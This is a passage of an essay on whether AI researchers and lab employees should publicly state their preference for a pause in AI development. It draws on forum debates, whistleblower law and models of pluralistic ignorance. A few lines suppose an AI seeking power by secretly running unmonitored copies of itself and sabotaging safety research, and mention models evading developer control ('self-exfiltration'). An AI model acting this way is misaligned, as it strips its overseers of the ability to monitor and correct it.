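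Some readers of Christiano's post thought that even this much candour could do harm. One agreed that a good enough pause would solve the problem, but didn't want people to publicise this widely. They feared a purity test in which scientists must endorse the most extreme policy because it would work in theory, as if every climate scientist had to call for the end of capitalism. Another commenter replied that saying "if this happened, it would solve the problem" does not endorse a policy, and that one can recommend something else in the same statement. The first doubted that the public would notice the difference. The second then suggested including the sentence in every detailed policy proposal but not on bumper stickers.

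That compromise suits Petra well. A committee can understand a witness who prefers one thing and recommends another, and her written testimony has room for two more sentences.

Karnofsky doesn't seem to have lost influence by being candid, since he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its scaling policy. But he was already prominent and was writing for readers who took the risk seriously, so he had more protection than a junior researcher would have in front of a hostile committee.

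The later history of the scaling policies shows the risk of having kept quiet in 2023 to protect them. Anthropic's original policy gave many people the impression that the company would pause alone if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company substantially changed the policy in February 2026, mainly on the ground that slowing down alone would leave it behind less responsible developers. Karnofsky defended the change and thought the policies had improved safety in some ways, such as by making models harder to misuse. But he also wrote that governments had not come close to requiring pauses under any conditions. An expert who hid their wish for a pause so that these policies could lead to one would have got much less than they hoped for. Speaking out might have achieved even less, but the choice to stay silent depended on an uncertain political forecast.

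### How much does bluntness cost?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks experts overestimate how much they lose by speaking candidly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that if a speaker acts as if it were shameful to believe that AI will kill everyone, listeners will pick up on this and tend to treat the belief as shameful too. By courage he means plainly naming what one takes to be the real problem, without being rude. He suggests telling a senator, for example, that the two of them needn't agree and can still work together where their interests overlap.

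Some of his evidence comes from meetings with officials. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

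Soares also cites the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the about seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public.

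Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction, but they didn't. The legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped draft it, concluded that it was slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an attempt to hamper an ordinary industry. He thought that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that listeners notice when something seems wrong. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

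One of Soares's critics in the comments said that the dinner shows which beliefs officials will accept, but little about how to express them. The critic also couldn't see who would have switched to supporting a stronger SB 1047, and thought that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares had also suggested that experts sound unsure because they get lost in arguments over whether the risk is 25% or 90%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris doubted that this was a big effect, and added that people find it annoying when someone treats a disputed claim as obvious.

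Another critic objected that they couldn't honestly announce that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop they wanted, because they put the risk nearer 25% and thought a movement to stop AI could make matters much worse. They compared such an announcement to Iranian leftists' calls to end the Shah's regime, made without foreseeing what would replace it. Someone replied that people with such doubts often tell outsiders that stopping is naive without adding that they would stop if they could. The critic agreed, admitted to having done this, and was now trying to say more consistently that they wished people wouldn't build such systems.

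Their exchange is more useful than the argument about SB 1047 because it shows what an honest moderate can say. Someone who fears a badly designed pause has a real reason to avoid the slogan but can still explain the preference behind it.

Other evidence suggests that officials will listen. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) covers a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where discussion of AI turned to existential fears. The campaign group ControlAI reports that since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff on extinction and a global ban. However, ControlAI has an interest in looking successful, and lawmakers who attend a meeting may not vote for what they hear there.

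Raising less alarming concerns instead may also fail to win people over. In a comment on Soares's essay, a former PauseAI organiser said the group had tried to recruit people through other worries about AI. It got an 80,000-member Facebook group of artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, and nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that people tend to sound slightly off when they make arguments they consider secondary, and that measures against AI-assisted terrorism wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. But he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics.

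This suggests that mentioning extinction to officials in private does less damage to an expert's influence than many experts assume. There is much weaker evidence that the same is true of calling for a pause in public. The members of Congress who liked the book stayed silent, which suggests that they, at least, still expected speaking out to hurt them.

One of the endorsements is a useful model for Simon because it combines doubt with support. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that the current path would lead to extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

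### Why people who agreed with a ban would not sign

The 2025 essay that Ishual co-wrote discusses the objections of researchers who agreed that a ban on superintelligence would be good but wouldn't sign a statement for one. Many would have worded it differently or wanted it to mention their own main concern. The essay replies that almost everyone has a favourite wording, but a public statement has to be short, and changing it means going back to everyone who has already signed. It adds that signatories can publish their reservations separately, but accepts that people shouldn't sign something that misstates their view. One commenter blamed the procedure and advised asking researchers what they would sign before drafting anything.

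Other researchers couldn't support a permanent ban, or one with no clear way to lift it. The essay answers that any ban can be overturned, and that the aim was a ban about as firm as those on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. The Future of Life Institute's statement, reproduced in plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), largely meets this objection by setting conditions for ending the prohibition. A reader who agreed with those conditions would need another reason not to sign.

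Another objection is that superintelligence is too tempting for governments to give up. The essay points to human cloning, which humanity has so far declined to pursue, although it could in theory have given a country a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. The comparison is weak because a clone takes twenty years to grow up and AI companies expect to profit much sooner. Still, it shows that governments sometimes forgo a powerful technology.

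Judgements of what is feasible also go out of date. In 2023 Christiano thought a global pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the request for tools to slow AI down if necessary. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An enforced pause might still be out of reach. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that leading labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, although training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. But an expert who decided in 2023 that no serious person could talk about slowing down, and never reconsidered, would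 have been staying silent out of habit.

Some researchers wanted to save the safety community's limited political capital. The essay replies that signing a statement doesn't use up that capital, because the signatories have good arguments if anyone attacks them. It adds that silence is also harmful, because others are telling the public that the danger is imaginary. The first reply is too confident, since people with good arguments often lose their reputations. The second is better, but it doesn't help someone like Simon, who thinks the danger is largely imaginary. He could say that his silence leaves the alarmists unanswered.

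Others would rather wait for a disaster before speaking, when politicians will be ready to act. The economist Milton Friedman held that major policy changes usually come when advocates skilfully use a crisis. The essay accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that advocates have to prepare beforehand. If nobody knows by then that many experts favour a ban, a frightened government may do something else. Signing early did not waste the 2023 extinction statement, which was still useful in conversation two years later.

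Another problem with waiting for a disaster before giving one's opinion is that there may never be one dramatic enough to change policy. A sceptic of PauseAI argued that an AI system that wanted power might avoid killing anyone at first, and could secretly run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company and sabotage safety research. The sceptic took this as a reason not to put much hope in campaigning for a pause, but it is at least as good a reason for experts not to wait.

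### What these reasons can excuse

Most of the reasons are good reasons not to campaign. Petra may think that a pause is unlikely, that she knows too little about treaties, that PauseAI has the wrong demands, or that her time is better spent on the bill. Any of these would justify skipping protests and not signing petitions, but none explains why she couldn't tell a member who asks that she would prefer a pause and isn't working for one.

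Petra has reason to choose where she discusses the subject, since opponents may quote her. She may leave it out of a short opening statement and put it in an essay, where it is harder to reduce to one line. The worry about crying wolf is a reason to speak carefully. The boy in the fable knew there was no wolf, whereas Petra would be giving an honest estimate, and she can say in advance that ten years without a disaster would not prove it wrong.

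An expert can also stay silent now to keep her credibility for later, if she can name what would lead her to speak. She might wait until a committee has voted in March, or until a colleague has published some test results. If no event would ever lead her to speak, she has no later use for that credibility.

Petra can't justify her silence by hoping that the members will take her for a moderate, because that hope depends on their being wrong about her. It is harder to judge a silence that hides where she hopes the bill will lead. One commenter on Christiano's post rejected the idea that political influence is a limited resource, arguing that small measures make larger ones easier because governments can easily give an existing regulator more tasks but find it hard to abolish one. If that is right, Petra has less need to save her influence, but the members also have a good reason to ask about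 her aims. A legislator deciding whether to take a first step may fairly want to know whether its supporters see it as a step towards halting the industry. If Petra hopes it is, she can't tell him that her view of a pause is a separate subject.

The same goes for Simon if he has a second motive for backing the bill, such as hoping that a mild law will remove the pressure for a strict one. When the journalist asks why he supports the bill, he could keep his estimate of extinction risk to himself, but he couldn't honestly tell her that he cares only about consumers.

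## What do employees of AI companies owe the public?

Petra has not helped build the systems she fears. If she took a job at a frontier lab, she would have stronger reasons both to tell the public what she thinks and to keep it to herself.

As an employee, she would know more than an outsider, because staff see test results first and can watch how the company behaves when a deadline is close. Ross's duty not to injure people hardly applied to her as an outsider, but an employee who helps train models that she believes may kill people is adding to the danger, even if the company could replace her within a week. People who expose others to a risk owe them more of an explanation than people who merely notice it. Her presence may also reassure the public, because the company can point to its safety researchers when asked whether it takes the risk seriously.

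On the other hand, the employee has made promises. Her contract will require her to keep the company's secrets, and breaking it could do real harm, for instance by helping a thief or a less careful rival. She also owes her employer some loyalty, so she should do her work honestly and not speak in the company's name without permission. But loyalty doesn't seem to require her to agree with the company about a pause in AI development, or to pretend that she does.

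Confidentiality does not justify silence about a view that rests on public arguments. Petra can say that an enforced pause would be better than the race without giving away a secret, because anyone can read the arguments behind her view. But if she doubled her estimate of the risk because an unpublished test went badly, rivals could infer something about the test from the new figure. She would then have to decline to give a figure, because repeating the old one as her current estimate would be a lie. If the test revealed a specific danger, her promise of confidentiality would also conflict with the duty to warn.

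Ordinarily an employee can do as Kant's clergyman does and publish her own view under her own name, and this includes employees who are sceptical of the risk. Suppose Simon joined the safety team at a lab whose chief executive warns of extinction, and he thought the warnings were nonsense. The public would learn something from his disagreement, and he could express it without revealing any secrets.

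### A demand to speak from inside

In 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau (Ishual, who co-wrote the essay on researchers who would not sign) used LessWrong to address staff like Petra, who join a lab to make AI safer, think the race is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or loss of power, and would prefer a ban. They want these people to tell the public that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until it knew how to do so safely. A blog comment or podcast remark is enough if outsiders can understand it. By their standard, a researcher hasn't spoken out if her own colleagues can't tell whether she would prefer a ban to the race.

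They don't ask anyone to resign or to call the employer's conduct insane. A researcher can say that she will help her company compete for as long as there is a race, and that she would support stopping everyone. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States kept its nuclear weapons while people made clear that they wanted a joint reduction. Staff with influence should also press the company to let employees speak without official retaliation, and say so publicly if it refuses. (Bagiński and Buteau also want other people to praise staff who speak out and distrust those who don't.)

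One of their reasons is that the job changes people. Someone joins to steer the company, makes one concession after another, and eventually stays only because a worse person might take the post. They advise anyone tempted by such a job to ask how surprised they would be to find, some years later, that they had stopped trying to steer the company. Another reason is that silence protects people who joined for the salary or the status, since outsiders can't tell them apart from the sincere ones.

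Buteau also describes a conversation based on many he has had with friends at the labs. The friend fears losing face with colleagues, and perhaps getting fired. Buteau answers that asking governments to bind every company is more loyal than nagging one's own employer to accept voluntary limits, because only the voluntary limits would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. He is right about the rivals, but an enforced halt could destroy much of the company's value even if it bound everybody equally, so an employer might well prefer the nagging. A better answer is that loyalty doesn't require employees to hide their political views to protect the share price.

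The demand covers only staff who would prefer a ban, but the reasons for it also apply to other employees. A safety team member who privately finds talk of extinction silly can conceal that view in the same way, and doing so misinforms the public just as much. One commenter proposed something closer to a general rule, writing that what matters is for employees to feel comfortable stating their views honestly even when they disagree with their employer.

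### What staff said they thought

Several lab employees replied and disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe seems really bad. Another participant opposed any ban or pause but supported Gao in speaking his mind, and thought it important for OpenAI and other labs to have a culture that allows it.

One OpenAI employee, who felt good about making the company's models more capable, opposed a pause partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and break promises, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. An Anthropic employee who does similar work called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and preferred slowing development by a factor of five to ten, with the option of pausing. This person considered it a downside that their job sped up the race, but still thought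 the job was probably good on balance because they wanted Anthropic in particular to have influence.

These replies can't show how common each view is, since people who feared for their jobs had a strong reason not to post. They do show that someone can want to slow down while working to build more capable models, so nobody can safely infer an employee's opinion from their work. The Anthropic employee also said that voicing such views inside the company had not had particularly bad consequences, but doubted that this was true at other labs.

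### Nanda and Soares on tractability and influence

The longest reply came from Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally. He declined to do what the post asked because he thought a ban was politically infeasible and doubted that governments would carry one out well. He also didn't think making AI safe was so hard that every other plan must fail. He said readers were free to treat his refusal as suspicious, but asked them to remember that he might simply disagree.

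Nate Soares answered that the feasibility of a stop was not what mattered most to him. He thought policymakers were unsure whether the race and its dangers were real, partly because people at the labs never said that the world would be better without the race. If they did, he thought, officials would understand the situation better and might act more sensibly in ways nobody can predict, even without a treaty.

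Soares is more convincing here, since he was asking people to state a preference, not to campaign for it. But Nanda fairly pointed out that a stated preference may convey little. He agreed with Gao's sentence, but observed that someone could also agree with it while giving researchers a 50% chance of solving the problem in time and wanting the labs to carry on until then. A legislator who heard only that sentence would learn almost nothing about what Gao wanted. Staff who speak would help more by adding what they would support and what downsides they would accept.

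They then argued about influence inside the company. Nanda expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people whose cooperation he needs. He wasn't worried about getting fired, because that would create a martyr. He feared that senior figures would start to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them, and he thought this had already happened to some degree. He thought an internal memo or candid comments in company-wide chat channels would be more effective and less risky. Soares agreed that for a researcher with no public profile, an earnest attempt to change the company's culture was probably even better than a public statement.

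A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind agreed with Soares. They had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, but saw in hindsight that there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. They thought hardly anyone in a company acts on their own opinion of what is embarrassing, because everyone is watching everyone else. They concluded that working quietly from inside does little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo. Their evidence was that in Washington, the arrival of ChatGPT had more effect than years of discreet lobbying. Another commenter replied that ChatGPT changed minds by showing what AI could do, so the example is little evidence for the effect of brave people speaking up.

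Nobody in the thread had good evidence about which method changes companies more, but that matters less to the ethical question than they supposed. An employee who is candid in the company's chat channels may have done everything she owes her colleagues. Legislators and voters can't read those channels, so if she also owes the public something, she has not yet provided it.

### Speaking to the media with permission

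Nanda explained that employees of a large company may speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only as long as the company trusts them not to produce an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and its makers agree because they want to interview other staff later. Speakers can get some alarming ideas through by using jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from the data centre. Nanda himself says only true things and avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile.

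Soares had in mind only a friendly aside, before or after the technical conversation, in which a researcher would mention that of course the whole situation is ridiculous and stopping would be better. He accepted that a company could object to an employee who went from podcast to podcast denouncing the industry for two hours. Nanda thought that even after the aside, the speaker would probably lose permission to do further interviews, perhaps after a warning, and that only someone who then carried on against instructions would risk being fired.

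Soares considered the loss of permission bad enough. He thought a company that lets its researchers discuss safety in public only if they leave out their alarm is using them to make itself look responsible. Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into it. He argued that press officers are employed to protect the company's image, not to weigh the fate of the world, and that their rules are weak evidence of how its engineers or senior managers would behave in a crisis. Soares replied that anyone who received a warning therefore had good reason to ask senior people whether they stood behind it.

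Nanda also thought audiences should always assume that someone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. If everyone did, a guarded interview would deceive nobody. But he admitted that people who assumed he was completely frank on a recent podcast might draw wrong conclusions from it. He was sad about that but considered it an acceptable downside.

His rule also leaves careful listeners knowing that the speaker is holding something back, but not whether she is more or less worried than she sounds. A researcher at DeepMind may be more worried, while one at a company that publicises the danger may be less so. Companies have their safety staff give interviews partly because audiences do trust them. An employee who accepts the restrictions can at least say at the start that her employer has approved the interview and that she won't discuss whether development should stop.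 If the communications department cuts that sentence, she will know that it wants listeners to believe she is speaking freely.

### When silence becomes a reason to resign

Soares thought that a researcher who would lose her job for saying "I wish Earth would stop" would do better to leave and publicly give that as her reason. He thought her departure would make news and help others speak. He expected that she could do similarly good work elsewhere, such as at Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger could apparently voice such views and stay. Soares also argued that the companies use safety research to justify taking the risk, so the people who do it lend approval that they should not give lightly. He thought policymakers would take notice if these researchers all resigned together.

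Nanda doubted it. Much of the work of turning a raw model into a usable product could look like safety research to a policymaker, and most of the people who do that work would stay. He thought that someone very worried about extinction should join a lab only if doing so would reduce the risk overall. Interviews were a small part of his own work, and he thought that discovering an ordinary corporate press policy shouldn't change the decision.

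Nanda's standard is about results, but under duty-based ethics a job that does good on balance may still require its holder to do something wrong. A press policy like the one he describes doesn't seem to require that, since it restricts official appearances but leaves other ways of stating a view, and an imperfect duty of candour allows an employee to choose among them. If a company forbade her to state her view anywhere, even when a legislator asked, she could never fulfil the duty while she worked there, and could justify staying only for a limited time and a definite purpose. The case for leaving is clearest when a company presents her as evidence that its researchers are content, though she isn't, and won't let her correct it, because she would be helping to deceive people for as long as she stayed. Kant similarly argued that a clergyman may preach doctrines he has doubts about but must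 resign if he finds that they contradict the heart of religion.

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### What companies could forbid

From about 2022, as they began to sell products, DeepMind, OpenAI and other AI companies tightened their control over what staff could publish and post, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances.

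When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, *Request to AGI organizations* asked the labs to state their own positions and encourage employees to share theirs. It accepted that silence is sometimes the best strategy, but said a lab that chose it should announce that it was staying silent for now and explain why. By the paper's count, seven DeepMind researchers and engineers had signed the pause letter, along with nobody from Anthropic and probably no researchers from OpenAI. The long list of employees who signed the 2026 statement on pacing AI research suggests that speaking has become easier, though asking for the means to slow down is much safer than asking for a halt.

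Until 2024 some companies also restricted people who had left. In May of that year Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and not to mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and released former staff from them. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has discontinued and no longer enforces. He thinks it was wrong to have them.

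A promise someone makes to avoid losing pay they have already earned carries little moral weight. The secrecy also harmed everybody else. Even listeners who followed Nanda's advice and allowed for current employees' caution would have expected former employees to speak freely, and would have taken their silence as a sign that they had nothing bad to report.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the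 dangers that concerned them were not yet covered by any law.

### What whistleblower law protects

California has since partly met these demands. Under SB 53, passed in 2025, a company that develops frontier models may not punish certain employees for disclosing that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such disclosures. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading the control of its developer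 or user (Counsel Stack, 2026).

California's SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (FindLaw). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI finds the boundary of that group unclear. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* puts the excluded staff in the thousands and argues that companies could lawfully have disciplined, sued or fired many of the insiders who have spoken out.

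A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to hurry it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security lapses or an "AI violation". The bill defines a violation to include any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI thinks this fills a significant gap, because employees wouldn't need to show that anyone broke a law. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that a reasonable belief would be enough, and that companies could no longer use arbitration clauses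 to suppress disclosures.

California's rules may not last in their present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites a congressional office as saying that another federal package would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

These protections do little for an employee who wants to say on a podcast that the world should pause. SB 53 could protect Petra if she found that a model had evaded her company's controls and told the attorney general. But if she told a journalist that she would prefer an international halt, she wouldn't be reporting a violation or a particular incident, and journalists aren't on the law's list of recipients. She might argue under the federal bill that building superintelligence at all is a danger her employer has failed to respond to. The bill's word "specific" makes that difficult, since she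 mostly fears systems that don't exist yet.

Treating reports and opinions differently makes some sense, because a report can give the authorities a fact they have no other way to learn, whereas they can get arguments for and against a pause from many people. Still, an employee's opinion of a pause may be just what a legislator wants to know, and the employee has to give it without the protection that reports receive. That makes speaking riskier for her, though not by much if she is senior and could find another job in a month.

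Good figures on how many employees stay silent out of fear are hard to find. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by a marketing agency, Movchan, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted and 40% fear of losing equity. The 82% figure is weak evidence about the industry, because a percentage alone gives no reason to think the respondents were representative. The question also concerned internal meetings and covered worries about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count among the 82% even if they had no opinion on a pause.

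### Declaring an interest

Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the risks of AI, among other things. Before he took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its model Claude, he and the company agreed that he would get its approval for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though he would keep the communications staff informally updated. He also expected subtler pressures from colleagues and lack of time, and wrote that if they kept him from writing what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

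He then gave his view of his new employer, Anthropic. He puts the probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with what is known today. He supports a coordinated effort to prevent it, but doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, and on balance he thinks the company does more good than harm. He wanted readers to know how far they could take his accepting the job as an endorsement. He also said he would not feel obliged to speak up every time he disagreed with the company.

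One reader thought Carlsmith had written a complete justification for turning the job down and was contorting his reasoning to accept it. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. Who was right hardly matters for the ethics of silence, because the first reader could make the accusation only after Carlsmith had laid out the case against himself. His post also shows that an Anthropic employee can say almost everything Bagiński and Buteau ask for. But Carlsmith had a reputation and could negotiate before he signed, so a new graduate might not have the same freedom.

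Financial incentives are harder to deal with. Carlsmith acknowledged that a salary and shares might make him less willing to push for anything that hurt the company's business. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but admitted that some risk would remain.

Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president gave him a conflict of interest that he could not remove. When he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was moving to a think tank to write about AI risk, a reader suggested that he might be among the ten people who would lose most from a pause, and asked whether the couple would sell their Anthropic shares. Karnofsky answered that the decision was his wife's and that the shares carried important voting rights. Selling them would not make him impartial, because he would still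 be married to her. He called it a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away" and left readers to decide how far to discount his arguments. He added that he persistently tried to make sure the people he dealt with knew he would prefer a pause.

Telling people about the shares doesn't replace telling them the view. A legislator who knows only that a witness owns part of an AI company will probably guess that he opposes a pause, and in Karnofsky's case she would be wrong. A shareholder who says he would stop the industry is speaking against his own interest, which is some evidence that he means it. One who says a pause is unnecessary may be sincere and right, but the legislator has more reason to check his arguments. Simon's first employer, which raises money to prevent extinction, creates the opposite bias, since anyone there who plays down the danger is speaking against their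 own financial interest.

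## How does silence change what other people think is reasonable?

Few voters or legislators will read the technical arguments about AI risk. They judge which positions are reasonable partly by what informed people seem to think, and they form that impression from silences as well as statements. So when Petra doesn't tell the committee at the hearing that she wants a pause, its members may find it a little harder to believe that any serious researcher wants one, and the next researcher may find it a little harder to tell them so.

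### How much a silence should count

An observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, to work out how much to infer from a silence. The observer divides the probability of the silence under one hypothesis by its probability under another, then multiplies the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by that ratio.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that most experts favour a pause and that few do. Speaking out is rare, so any given expert will probably be silent either way. Say the probability of silence is 0.90 if most experts favour a pause and 0.98 if few do. One silence multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which lowers the observer's belief that most experts favour a pause from 50% to about 48%. Ten independent silences have a much larger effect:

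odds = 1 × (0.90/0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43, so probability ≈ 0.43/1.43 ≈ 30%

A statement shifts an observer's belief far more than a silence does. On the same invented figures, an expert calls for a pause with probability 0.10 if most experts favour one and 0.02 if few do, so a single call multiplies the odds that most favour a pause by five. If one of the ten experts calls for a pause and nine stay silent, the observer's belief that most favour one rises to about 70%. An expert who assumes that a single statement would have little effect among so many silences may therefore be underrating it.

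The calculation only works if silence is more probable under one hypothesis than the other. If employers' rules keep staff quiet whatever they think, the ratio is one, and the observer should stay at 50% however many experts say nothing. The silences also have to be independent. When ten researchers at one lab decline interviews because the same press officer told them to, the observer learns nothing about the researchers' views. Neel Nanda's advice to assume that company representatives are holding back is sound by this reasoning, but it is hard for listeners to follow because most of them don't know what the rules are.

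Doubters' silence has the opposite effect, making alarm seem more common among experts than it is. Suppose half of 200 experts are alarmed and half are not. If 20 of the alarmed experts speak in public and only four of the doubters do, a listener who treats the speakers as a fair sample will conclude that five in six experts are alarmed.

Each silent expert can truthfully say that her silence moved the observer by only two points or so. Derek Parfit attacked this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases every victim's pain, and he argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if its own effect is unnoticeable. His argument weakens the excuse that one silence is too small to matter, though keeping quiet is far less serious than torture and the argument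 doesn't settle when Petra should speak. It also helps explain how the public can end up badly misinformed although nobody has deceived it, since none of the silent experts need be relying on the mistake.

### Hiding a view that many people share

Experts can also misread one another's silence. A researcher who is worried but keeps quiet out of caution may assume that her quiet colleagues are not worried. If they are all keeping quiet for the same reason she is, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do.

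In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking habits on campus than they believed the average student to be. Over one term, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined. This suggests that some people who wrongly think others disagree with them may give up their view as well as hide it.

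A much larger case concerns climate policy. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) asked a representative sample of 6,119 Americans whether they supported measures such as a carbon tax, and what share of other Americans they thought did. Between 66% and 80% supported the measures or were worried about the climate, but the average guesses were only 37% to 43%. Some of this error can be explained by people's tendency to guess near the middle when they are unsure of a percentage, which makes them underestimate any large majority. But these guesses were below half, so Americans were mistaking a majority position for a minority one. The survey doesn't show that silence caused this mistake, which could also come from news coverage that gives opponents equal space.

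In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied people who go further than silence and misstate their preferences in public because of social pressure. He called this preference falsification. Petra and Simon would both be doing it if they chose to lie outright. When many people do it, a society can look far more settled than it is. Kuran pointed to a poll of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it a year earlier.

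Kuran also thought that people who hide a preference tend to hide the facts and arguments behind it, since these would give them away. Others may then sincerely come to hold the official view because they have never heard the case against it. In the AI debate, hiding the arguments could do more harm than hiding the preferences. A legislator can learn from a poll that some researchers want a pause, but not how they would answer the objection that China would carry on.

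### The spiral of silence

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that people fear isolation and keep checking which opinions are gaining support. Those who sense that theirs is losing support talk about it less, she argued, which makes it look even less popular, and so more of its supporters go quiet. To test this, she asked people to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger in the compartment.

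Later studies have found that people are more willing to speak when they think others agree with them, but the effect is small. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan (1997) combined 17 surveys of more than 9,500 people and found a correlation of about 0.05. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies of more than 27,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.10. Squaring 0.10 gives 0.01, so perceived support explained about 1% of the variation in willingness to speak.

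The correlation also doesn't show which way the influence runs, because outspoken people may assume that everyone agrees with them. Defenders of the theory can reply that small effects add up over many rounds of a spiral, which a survey taken at one moment wouldn't detect. Matthes and colleagues did find a stronger link when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours. An AI researcher's colleagues may be more like friends than strangers, which would make the stronger correlation the better guide, but that is a guess based on studies of ordinary citizens.

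### Why one cautious person can silence eight others

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that two groups with nearly identical opinions can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten researchers all want a pause, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 were raised to 2, the first researcher would still speak, but the other nine would stay silent because each would be waiting for at least two people to go first. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An outsider would conclude in the first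 case that the whole profession wanted a pause, and in the second that one crank wanted it and nine sensible colleagues did not.

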